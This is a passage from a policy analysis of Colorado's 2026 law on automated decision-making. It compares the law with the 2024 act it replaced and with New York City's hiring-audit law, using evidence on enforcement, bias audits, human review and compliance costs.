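Some vendors may argue that the law does not apply to their products. Cody Barela, a Denver technology lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that makers of hiring tools might describe the intended purpose as "just to organize". The argument looks weak for this tool, because the statute lists ranking among the ways a system can affect a decision. But the vendor's description can matter even if the employer's use is covered. A vendor has to supply documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or otherwise provided the tool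 to materially influence such decisions. The employer has to give the applicant details of the system only to the extent that the vendor supplied the necessary information. If the vendor persuades a court that it offered the tool only as a filing aid, the applicant may get a letter with little information about the tool.

Rodriguez was right that the law requires no testing. The lack of required testing also weakens the duty to disclose, because vendors must tell their customers only about "known" limitations, whereas the 2024 law covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" ones. A vendor that has never checked how its tool treats people with employment gaps may have nothing to report about them, although it could easily have foreseen the problem.

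Axios' statement that companies no longer have to explain their systems is too broad, since vendors still owe their customers documentation. Representative Jennifer Bacon, one of the bill's House sponsors, told a committee that developers should explain their systems to the companies that use them and not so much to the attorney general. The documentation gives the freight company instructions and warnings but leaves the company to decide whether to investigate further. The company is happy with its 40 résumés and has little reason to wonder about the other 360.

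The repeal removed the required assessments, and how much protection the applicant lost depends partly on how well companies would have done them. Her remaining protection depends on whether rejected people actually ask for reviews.

### Decisions that the law leaves to other rules

She would have the same rights if the employer were a hospital or an insurance company, but much weaker rights if she were the hospital's patient or the insurer's customer. EPIC complains that many industries likely to use automated decisions are exempt, and the Colorado General Assembly did write separate terms for several of them.

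| Who is deciding | What the 2026 law requires | Other rules that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, about a policy or claim | Nothing, if the insurer is subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms | That statute bans unfair discrimination, and the state insurance commissioner may write rules on notices |
| Hospital, clinic or health plan covered by HIPAA, about a patient | A general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with more detail for decisions on financial assistance | Federal health-privacy law and existing discrimination law |
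| User of a medical device that the FDA oversees | No notice, explanation or review for the device | FDA oversight of the device |
| Lender, about credit | Notice, explanation, correction and review | Federal credit law; one letter can satisfy both sets of notice rules |
| School covered by FERPA, about a student | Notice, correction and review through its existing procedures | Federal student-records law |
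| Insurer or hospital, about a job | The same duties as other employers | Existing employment law |

(HIPAA is the federal health-privacy law that covers most hospitals, doctors and health plans. FERPA is its counterpart for student records, and the FDA is the federal Food and Drug Administration.)

The "notice-only" charge is closest to the truth in health care. Suppose a hospital uses software to choose which patients enter a diabetes management program, and the software wrongly ranks one patient as low-risk. The 2026 law entitles her to a general notice that the hospital uses "advanced technologies", which the hospital may include with its other notices about patients' rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* points out that the statute does not define "advanced technologies". The law gives her no right to an explanation or review of the decision.

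The 2024 law had a much narrower exemption. It excused health-care organizations only when their systems made recommendations that were not high-risk and that took effect only if a provider acted on them. The law would probably still have covered software that largely decided who got into the diabetes program. So for patients, the repeal removed the individual rights as well as the testing.

The law has some exceptions. A hospital that uses covered ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help must describe the software's role and the types of information it relied on, and explain how to request a correction or, where applicable, a review. But the hospital can provide this information in a general disclosure in advance, so a patient it turns down may never get a letter about her own case. The exemption for health-care providers covers only those operating from a location in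 Colorado, so a clinic that treats Coloradans by video from Utah might owe them more than a clinic in Denver does.

The separate insurance statute deals directly with discrimination by algorithms and predictive models, which the 2026 law otherwise leaves to general anti-discrimination law. Someone whose car insurance premium doubles may therefore have more protection against a biased model than the rejected job applicant, but has no right under the 2026 law to an explanation or a human review. The insurance commissioner may write rules requiring insurers to give notices but does not have to. The 2024 law treated insurers in much the same way, so the repeal did not take these rights away from customers.

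The treatment of medical devices also has a precedent in the 2024 law, which exempted, among others, systems that a federal agency had approved or cleared. The new wording covers any device "subject to oversight" by the FDA. That seems broad enough to include devices that companies may sell without the agency's prior approval.

Lenders are not exempt, although summaries of the law sometimes suggest that they are. A lender that sends the federal credit notice must still offer a review. Bank customers may have gained from the change, because the 2026 law has no equivalent of the 2024 law's clause for banks and credit unions.

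### One enforcer, with no new money to enforce

If the freight company never sends the rejected applicant her letter, she cannot sue the company for failing to send it. She can complain to the attorney general, who alone enforces the law's notice, correction and review requirements. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, which carries a maximum penalty of $20,000 (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*). If a court counted each of the 360 missing letters as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $7.2 million.

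The company will probably owe nothing if this is its first offense and it made an honest mistake. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company of the violation if he thinks it can be cured, and the company then has 60 days to cure it. The company could send 360 late letters and close the matter. By then the dispatcher's job would be gone, and the statute does not say whether a late letter cures the harm to someone who might have won the job on review.

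Labor groups, including the AFL-CIO and CWA Local 7799, asked senators to remove the cure period, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee*. At the House hearing, opponents of the provision said it would keep the state from holding bad actors accountable. But the attorney general can skip the cure period if he can show that a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Careless companies benefit most from the provision, though they too lose the right to a warning after January 1, 2030.

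The 2024 law had no such waiting period, but it gave companies a defense if they followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk and found and fixed the violation themselves, through user feedback, testing or internal review. Under the 2026 law, a company can wait for the attorney general's letter and get the same leniency.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the budget year that began in July 2026, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. Armstrong and Vivek, nonpartisan legislative analysts, assigned the money to an assistant attorney general's work on the rules, not to enforcement, though critics could cite it as a tiny enforcement budget. The analysts estimated no added cost for the following year because they assumed that companies would mostly obey the law and that the department's existing staff would handle any complaints.

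The department is partly responsible for the low figure. McLeer (2026) explains in *SB26-189 JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* that the first estimate was $100,403 and 0.8 of a post, and that it fell after the department reduced its forecast of the work involved. The 2024 law was no better funded on this point. Its fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) also projected only a minimal increase in the department's workload.

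The lack of staff matters because an applicant who gets no notice and no letter may not know that a tool ranked her, so she has no reason to complain. Finding these violations would require inspecting employers that nobody has complained about. Some witnesses at the Senate hearing cited the attorney general's limited resources as a reason to let individuals sue, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race*. Mabrey has also called for private suits, which would be a new protection because the 2024 law ruled them out too.

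The public will get some figures on enforcement. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he filed, how many cure periods he offered and how many companies missed the deadline. But the legislature put this duty in the same subsection as the cure period, so both expire on January 1, 2030. Unless lawmakers extend the reporting duty, there will be two reports, and neither will cover the period after companies lose the right to a warning.

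Enforcement may also start slowly. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes a letter in which the attorney general's office says it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that the statement does not bind the office later. The rejected applicant has the opposite concern, because the office is unlikely to prioritize an employer that simply forgot to write to her.

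On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge in xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 law barred its enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI planned to seek. xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly requested the order. *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), from the employment-law blog Law and the Workplace, quotes the order as giving xAI 28 days to file its request after the state adopts final rules, including rules under a replacement law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the state could not investigate or penalize violations that occur during the wait.

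Armstrong and Vivek read the order as covering legislation that amends the 2024 law. If they are right and the order is still in force in January 2027, the freight company might never face a penalty for letters it failed to send that month. The case could also end before then. EPIC notes that the 2026 law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little to decide.

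### What an applicant can still sue over

The best reply to the critics is that if the tool discriminated against the applicant, she can still sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act without relying on the attorney general. The freight company cannot defend itself by pointing out that software made the ranking.

She may also be able to sue the vendor. Anti-discrimination laws mostly cover employers, landlords and others who deal with people directly, so a software company might argue that they do not apply to it. The 2026 law expressly mentions developers as possible defendants. Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's legislative director, welcomed this on behalf of a coalition of labor and consumer groups, telling The Colorado Sun that there was "now a path to hold developers accountable". Some of the people she spoke for thought the rest of the bill too weak. Morrison Foerster's reading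 suggests, though, that the provision may not change what a plaintiff has to prove.

Suppose she wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70 percent at fault for building in the penalty for gaps and the employer 30 percent at fault for never questioning it. The vendor's share is $70,000, and a contract clause making the employer pay it would be void. Without this rule, a vendor with enough bargaining power could sell a biased tool and make each customer pay the damages. The vendor may still buy insurance against such claims, which would weaken the rule's effect.

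The rule has an exception for uses the vendor did not intend. A vendor that sold a tool only for scheduling interviews, and supplied the required documentation, would not be liable under this section if an employer used the tool to reject people. The vendor could also enforce a contract clause making the employer pay. This is fair to a vendor whose customer ignored its instructions, but it gives every vendor a reason to describe the intended uses of its products as narrowly as possible.

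Dividing the fault could also hurt the applicant. If the vendor went bankrupt, she would want to collect the full $100,000 from the employer. The 2026 law does not create a right to do that, but it leaves the right in place where existing law provides it. The employer would argue that it owes only $30,000. She could answer that the statute also preserves all existing remedies, and a court would have to decide.

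A discrimination suit would not address the misread date, because that mistake had no connection with her illness or any other protected trait, even though it may have cost her the job. Her main protections against it are the correction and the review, subject to their conditions.

The penalty for gaps could support a claim, but she would have trouble discovering it. She learns from her letter that a tool ranked her, but not how it ranked other people who had been ill. The employer and the vendor hold that information, and she would probably have to sue before she could demand it. Under the 2024 law, the employer would at least have had to write a risk assessment, which her lawyer might have obtained during the case.

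The prospect of such suits gives companies a reason to test their tools, because a vendor that finds and removes the penalty avoids paying for it later. It can also discourage testing, because a company that learns its tool rejects disabled applicants too often and keeps using it has created evidence for the plaintiff. The 2026 law does not penalize companies for failing to test.

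## What notices, audits and human review have achieved elsewhere

Unlike Colorado, New York City penalizes employers that fail to test their automated hiring tools. Its Local Law 144 took effect on July 5, 2023. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law combines an audit requirement similar to one Colorado repealed with a notice requirement similar to one it kept, so its results are relevant to both sides' predictions.

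The audit compares how often the tool favors applicants of each sex and race. If the tool passes 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

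Colorado's 2024 law was stronger on this point, because it would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent the discrimination they found. It also covered disability, which New York's audits leave out, so they would not have measured whether the freight company's tool marked down people who had been ill. But New York requires an independent auditor, whereas a Colorado company could have written its own impact assessment.

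### What job seekers could find

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices in the fall of 2023 as if they were applying for jobs. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, the students found 14 audits and 12 notices.

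The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have emailed notices to applicants, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

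The search shows that the notices were of little practical use. Students who failed to find one had clicked through 17 pages on average. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by asking for a different selection process, but most applicants could only choose whether to apply. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not provide a different process unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

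Colorado's notice before use could easily fail as New York's did, since a link on a website can satisfy the 2026 law. The letter sent to applicants after a rejection is more promising, because they don't have to search for it and it tells them they can ask for a review. New York's law has no equivalent, so its failure is weak evidence against that part of Colorado's law.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

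Under New York's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies essentially judge for themselves whether they meet this test. Of 26 employers that answered the Cornell researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

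Two employers can therefore use the same tool but have different duties. The table applies New York's and Colorado's tests to three ways of using the same résumé score.

| How the employer uses the score | New York City | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the résumés below the top 40 | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The score counts for 30 percent, experience for 35 and a skills test for 35 | Does not apply | Applies | Probably applies |
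| A recruiter sees the score but decides entirely on other grounds | Does not apply | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |

The second row matters most because an employer in New York can escape the law by giving the score slightly less weight than another factor, even if the score still decides who gets many of the jobs. That change would probably not help an employer in Colorado, where the 2026 law requires only that the score be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. This difference weakens any prediction that Colorado employers will avoid the law as easily as New York employers did.

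A Colorado employer still makes the first judgment about whether the law covers it, and one that decides its score had no effect on its decisions will send no notices. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however the employer says it uses the result. The 2024 law's test was closer to that recommendation than the 2026 test, which relies more on the employer's account of its own decisions.

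### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, though some Fortune 500 companies may not use a tool that the law covers. Two of the six researchers, including Gerchick, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights.

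Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies' results may come from how they counted. Wright and colleagues counted individual impact ratios and found only nine of 386 below 0.8, though they also put the share above 0.8 at 96 percent, which would mean about 15 below. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has an independent 4 percent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is about 56 percent.

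Many of the ratios are also unreliable. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the true ratio would be 0.53 if the tool rejected them all and 1.2 if it passed them all.

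Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

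Other audits barely tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets employers pool their data, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Even a careful audit of pooled data could miss a problem caused by one employer's unusually high cutoff.

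Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Local Law 144's maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance* said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

This evidence supports arguments both for and against the 2024 law. Colorado would not have published the full assessments, so a company would have had less reason to hide a bad result or avoid looking for one, though the attorney general or an applicant's lawyer might still have obtained the assessment. But without an outside auditor or a standard calculation, the assessments might have been even less reliable than New York's audits.

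Wright and colleagues still see some value in the requirement, because it makes employers stop and discuss what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Neither study could measure whether discrimination fell, and neither measured what the audits cost. New York's experience therefore gives some support to the prediction that Colorado's assessments would have achieved little, but it doesn't show whether they would have been expensive.

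### An agency that waited for complaints

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The audit covered the work of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 through June 2025. Auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

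The auditors then rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations of specific requirements. That figure is not a count of companies that broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

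The department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new money for this work, and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations.

But a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls are misdirected and applicants cannot tell whether the law applies. Colorado may repeat this mistake. Its legislative analysts expected most companies to obey the 2026 law and existing staff to handle any complaints. If few complaints arrive in 2027, the state could conclude that the analysts were right, when the reason might be that rejected applicants never received the letters that would have told them to complain.

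The 2024 law would have had much the same weakness, since the attorney general was its only enforcer too. But it required companies to tell him about discrimination they discovered, which would have given him one source of information that did not depend on applicants. At most, the companies that tried to follow the law would have reported themselves.

New York's record could improve, since the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt, who report this, work for DCI Consulting. The firm produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and it would gain business from stricter enforcement.

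The department has since come under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Levine. It lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The published studies therefore describe Local Law 144 under weak enforcement, and employers may behave differently if Levine starts fining them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

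### Whether people correct a biased tool

Colorado's 2026 law relies on human reviewers to correct errors that companies no longer have to test for. An experiment at the University of Washington gives reason to doubt that reviewers will catch bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs with recommendations from a simulated AI system, and varied how strongly the system favored one race over another.

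The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which people evaluated equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian male job candidates. People who saw no AI recommendations showed little bias, while those who saw biased recommendations mostly adopted the bias. When the bias was severe, they followed the system about 90 percent of the time, the trade publication HR Dive reported.

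Real models can also be strongly biased. In an earlier University of Washington study, three language models ranking résumés favored names associated with white people 85 percent of the time and names associated with women only 11 percent of the time.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, the experiment did not test whether people overrule a recommendation that is clearly wrong. A single choice of a white candidate over an equally qualified Black one looked reasonable, and the bias was visible only across many choices.

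A reviewer in Colorado will have the same difficulty. The reviewer can catch a misread date by checking the résumé, but can't tell from a single résumé that the tool slightly favors white applicants. The reviewer may agree with every rejection without noticing that most of the people asking for reviews are Black.

The reviewer's task differs from the participants' in ways that should help. The participants made a first choice with a recommendation in front of them, whereas the reviewer reconsiders a rejection after the applicant has objected, perhaps explaining what went wrong. The 2026 law also says the reviewer must not default to the system's output, but it is uncertain how much such an instruction changes what people do.

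Suppose 30 people whom the tool wrongly rejected ask the freight company for a review. If the reviewer sided with the tool as often as participants sided with the severely biased system, only three would succeed. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for obvious errors such as a wrong date, but it may not be for close calls. Having the reviewer judge the résumé before seeing the tool's ranking would be an inexpensive precaution. The statute does not require this, though the attorney general's rules could.

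Training may help a little. HR Dive reports that bias fell 13 percent among participants who first took an implicit association test, a computer exercise meant to detect unconscious associations. Wilson said employers could also reduce bias by using better models. A better model would help all applicants, including the many who never ask for a review.

The result weakens the case for replacing testing with review, but it does not show that review of individual cases would have been better under the 2024 law. That law did not define human review, so a company might have satisfied it with an employee who glanced at the ranking and agreed. But it also required companies to look for bias before anyone applied. The 2026 law sets a better standard for reviewers but leaves them more to correct, because it dropped that requirement.

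### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders have decades of experience explaining why they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The text of Colorado's 2026 law may allow employers to make the same kind of statement, such as a letter saying only that an automated ranking determined the result.

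Credit notices have limits too. A lender may write "length of employment" without explaining whether the applicant's job history was too short or how much it lowered her score. But she still learns what to check, and if the reason comes from her credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any error in it.

Direct evidence on how often lenders' notices help applicants is hard to find. A good study would compare applicants who received specific reasons with similar applicants who received vague ones, and record how many in each group found an error, corrected it and then got a loan. It would also have to separate the effect of the notice from that of the free credit report, because job applicants in Colorado may have no equivalent report.

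Research on other disclosures is discouraging. Wright and colleagues cite work finding that notices help only some people in some circumstances, and that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take hundreds of hours a year. A refusal letter takes much less effort to read. It concerns a decision about the reader and arrives when she has a reason to care. These findings are therefore stronger evidence against the notice Colorado requires before use than against the letter it requires after a refusal.

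The 2024 law would have extended the federal approach to hiring, housing and other fields by requiring the principal reasons for a decision. Lenders have long given reasons in credit notices for very large numbers of decisions, including decisions based on scores, so it is hard to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. But it is also hard to show how many people it would have helped.

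### Colorado's attempt to test insurers' models

Colorado already has experience requiring companies to look for algorithmic discrimination. A 2021 statute, *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (C.R.S. 10-3-1104.9), prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly when they use outside data about consumers, such as credit scores and shopping habits, or models based on that data.

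Carlton Fields' *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* explains that the statute sets three conditions for unfair discrimination. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait, the correlation must produce a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, and the outcome must exceed what the insurance practice reasonably justifies. If shopping data raised Black customers' premiums by 15 percent but predicted only 5 percent higher claims, the extra cost could be unfair discrimination.

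The state's Division of Insurance began with life insurers. On September 21, 2023, it adopted a regulation on how these insurers must govern their data and models. Six days later it released a draft of a second regulation, which covered statistical tests for discrimination in deciding whom to insure, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023).

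Life insurers had to describe their tests in annual reports due on December 1, 2024, but the Colorado Division of Insurance acknowledges in *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* that it had not yet adopted rules establishing those tests. Insurers had written to ask what they should report. More than three years after the legislature acted, a specialist regulator dealing with one kind of insurance still had no required test, so the reports could not provide a common measure of how much discrimination the industry's models caused.

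The Colorado Division of Insurance nevertheless extended its governance rules to private car insurance and health benefit plans in *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). The amendment took effect on October 15, 2025, and since July 1, 2026 these insurers have had to show evidence of compliance when the Division asks, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

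The duties resemble some that Colorado repealed for other companies. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a requirement to determine whether the data and models lead to unfair racial discrimination, and to remedy any discrimination that quantitative testing detects. The expansion suggests that the Division considered the governance rules workable, but it is not evidence that they have made premiums fairer.

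The delay over testing suggests that the 2024 law would have been hard to enforce. That law would have applied to employers, landlords, lenders and schools at the same time, and it did not prescribe a common test either. Companies could have begun their assessments without one, as life insurers began their governance programs, but they would have chosen their own measures of discrimination. The attorney general would then have had trouble comparing companies' assessments or deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care.

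The 2026 law avoids that difficulty by requiring no tests, and it leaves the insurance rules in place. In 2027, a Colorado car insurer that uses outside data will still have to check whether its pricing model discriminates by race, but an employer won't have to do the same for the tool that ranks its job applicants.

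## The supporters' case for a workable law

Supporters of the 2026 law defend it as a law that companies can follow. They say the 2024 law was vague and expensive and gave businesses a reason to avoid Colorado. Few of them claim that the 2026 law will prevent more discrimination than mandatory assessments would have.

Governor Polis called the bill "a model for the rest of the country" when he signed it and said that replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Kim Brown Wilmsen, who chairs the board of the Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, made a more modest case to a House committee. She said the bill was "more workable than 205" (the 2024 law), better reflected the difference between developers and deployers, and focused on consequential decisions, as The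 Sum & Substance reported. Her last point hardly distinguishes the bill from the 2024 law, which also dealt mainly with consequential decisions.

Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and a work group member, told senators that the group had balanced the interests of businesses and consumers. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* (2026) presents her as a supporter, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) records that she testified to amend the bill. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who joined the negotiations, said more businesses could now call the bill "slightly better than 205".

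Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican, said the 2024 law would discourage technology businesses from coming to Colorado and "actually ran some off", according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026). (CBS called her the Senate minority leader, but its report on the signing gives that title to Cleave Simpson.)

The bill also had support from outside business. Adam Fox, deputy director of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative and a member of the work group, told senators that all sides had made concessions and that changes could upset the compromise. Representative Jennifer Bacon, a House sponsor, said lawmakers had started by asking who should be responsible when AI harms someone, which decisions were big enough to regulate, and how the law could help the people affected. She called the result a "hop" in the right direction, not a leap.

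### Whether the 2024 law was too vague

xAI's lawsuit called the 2024 law "unconstitutionally vague" and said it failed to define key terms, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain* (2026). No court had ruled on that claim when the state repealed the law.

*Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of an employer that uses software to discard incomplete job applications. The software affects who gets considered, but it only checks whether applicants filled in every box. Reason argues that the law did not explain how much a system had to assist in a decision to be covered. In 2025 the industry group TechNet made a similar complaint about the phrase "substantial factor" and asked lawmakers to consider limiting it to decisions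 that no human reviews, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

A list compiled by opponents of the law gives mixed evidence on whether it was clear. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report for the free-market Common Sense Institute, sorted 31 uses of AI by whether the 2024 law would treat them as consequential decisions. It answered yes or no for 29 and "maybe" for two, dating apps and software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients. That suggests most cases were clear. But it also answered yes for choosing which ads to show a user and for setting prices on shopping sites, which usually have nothing to do with access to a job, a loan or the other services the law listed. If researchers who studied the law could misread it, a small company might have too.

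Colorado's attorney general, who would have enforced the law, also had doubts about it. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) recommended a delay and warned of the risks of "prematurely adding unnecessary and problematic obligations".

The 2026 law settles some of these questions by excluding advertising and several other uses by name, but it leaves the main one open. The privacy lawyer David Stauss told Duball (2026), in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, that the definition of "materially influences" would be one of the most important topics for the attorney general's rules. Lawyers disagree on whether the new threshold is higher or lower than the old one. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests it may be lower, although a score that a loan officer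 looked at and ignored would more likely have counted under the old test.

Uncertainty about coverage should cost companies less under the new law because its duties are lighter. An employer that isn't sure whether the law covers its software can post a notice and send letters to be safe. Under the 2024 law, the same employer might have had to pay for an assessment every year without knowing whether a court would find that it had taken "reasonable care". The vagueness argument is more persuasive as a criticism of the old law's requirements than of its coverage.

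### What compliance would have cost

Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count risk-management programs and annual impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. That is a reasonable judgment by lawyers who advise businesses, but it doesn't include an estimate of the cost of either requirement.

Young and colleagues produced the most detailed cost estimates, modeling several scenarios for the 2024 law. All the losses in the table are for 2030, compared with what the researchers expected without the law.

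| Who bears the cost | Main assumption | Jobs lost | Lost economic output (GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, minimum case | Growth in venture investment falls 17 percent short | 328 | $61 million |
| AI developers, "more likely" case | It falls 39.6 percent short | 764 | $143 million |
| The whole technology sector | The sector's contribution to growth falls 40 percent short | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
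| All employers, for human resources | Spending on HR technology rises 10 percent | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Six industries that use AI | Production costs rise 1 percent | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |

The first two rows use figures from a study of venture investment in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The study found that one measure of investment fell by at least 17 percent and that the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. For the minimum case, Young and colleagues expected venture investment in Colorado to grow by $292 million in 2026 and subtracted 17 percent of that growth, or about $50 million. They then used an economic model to estimate the effect on jobs.

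The calculation in the third row applies the 40 percent figure to the technology sector's contribution to the state's growth, which raises the estimated job losses about fortyfold. But many technology companies pay for their growth out of sales, so a fall in the size of venture deals does not imply an equal fall in the whole sector's growth. The GDPR also applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, while most of the 2024 law's duties applied only to high-risk AI.

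The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) nevertheless cited the largest figures, saying the 2024 law had risked $5.5 billion in GDP and 30,000 jobs. The Chamber promoted the piece on its website.

The 1 percent cost increase in the last row is also an assumption. Young and colleagues chose it partly because they had little data, and they call it conservative. At that rate, a lender with $50 million in annual costs would spend $500,000 a year on compliance. They applied the increase to whole industries, including firms that don't use AI for important decisions and banks that the 2024 law might have treated as already compliant.

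The estimate for human resources starts from companies' actual spending, which averages $2,810 per employee, with 8.4 percent of that, or $236, going to technology. A 10 percent increase in the technology spending would add about $24 per employee, or $4,700 a year for the freight company with 200 workers. But Young and colleagues say the real increase is unknown. They took the 10 percent from research on how many work tasks language models could affect, and that research did not measure the cost of complying with a law.

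Their report mostly leaves out the benefits to consumers, so it can't show whether the 2024 law would have been worth its cost. It also can't show how much money the 2026 replacement will save, because it predates that law. Polis said at the signing that he was excited "to lower the cost of doing business". Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) links that remark to both bills he signed that day, but CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) links it to the other bill, which requires state agencies to review their regulations.

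Supporters often say that small businesses would have suffered most. A business chamber leader told Colorado Politics (2025) that small businesses couldn't afford the coming rules, but this was a prediction, and he gave no figure. The 2024 law already exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties. A property manager with 30 employees who bought a tenant-screening tool would probably still have had to send notices, explain refusals and handle appeals. Under the 2026 law, she must still send notices and explanations and offer a review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the new law has no exemption based on size.

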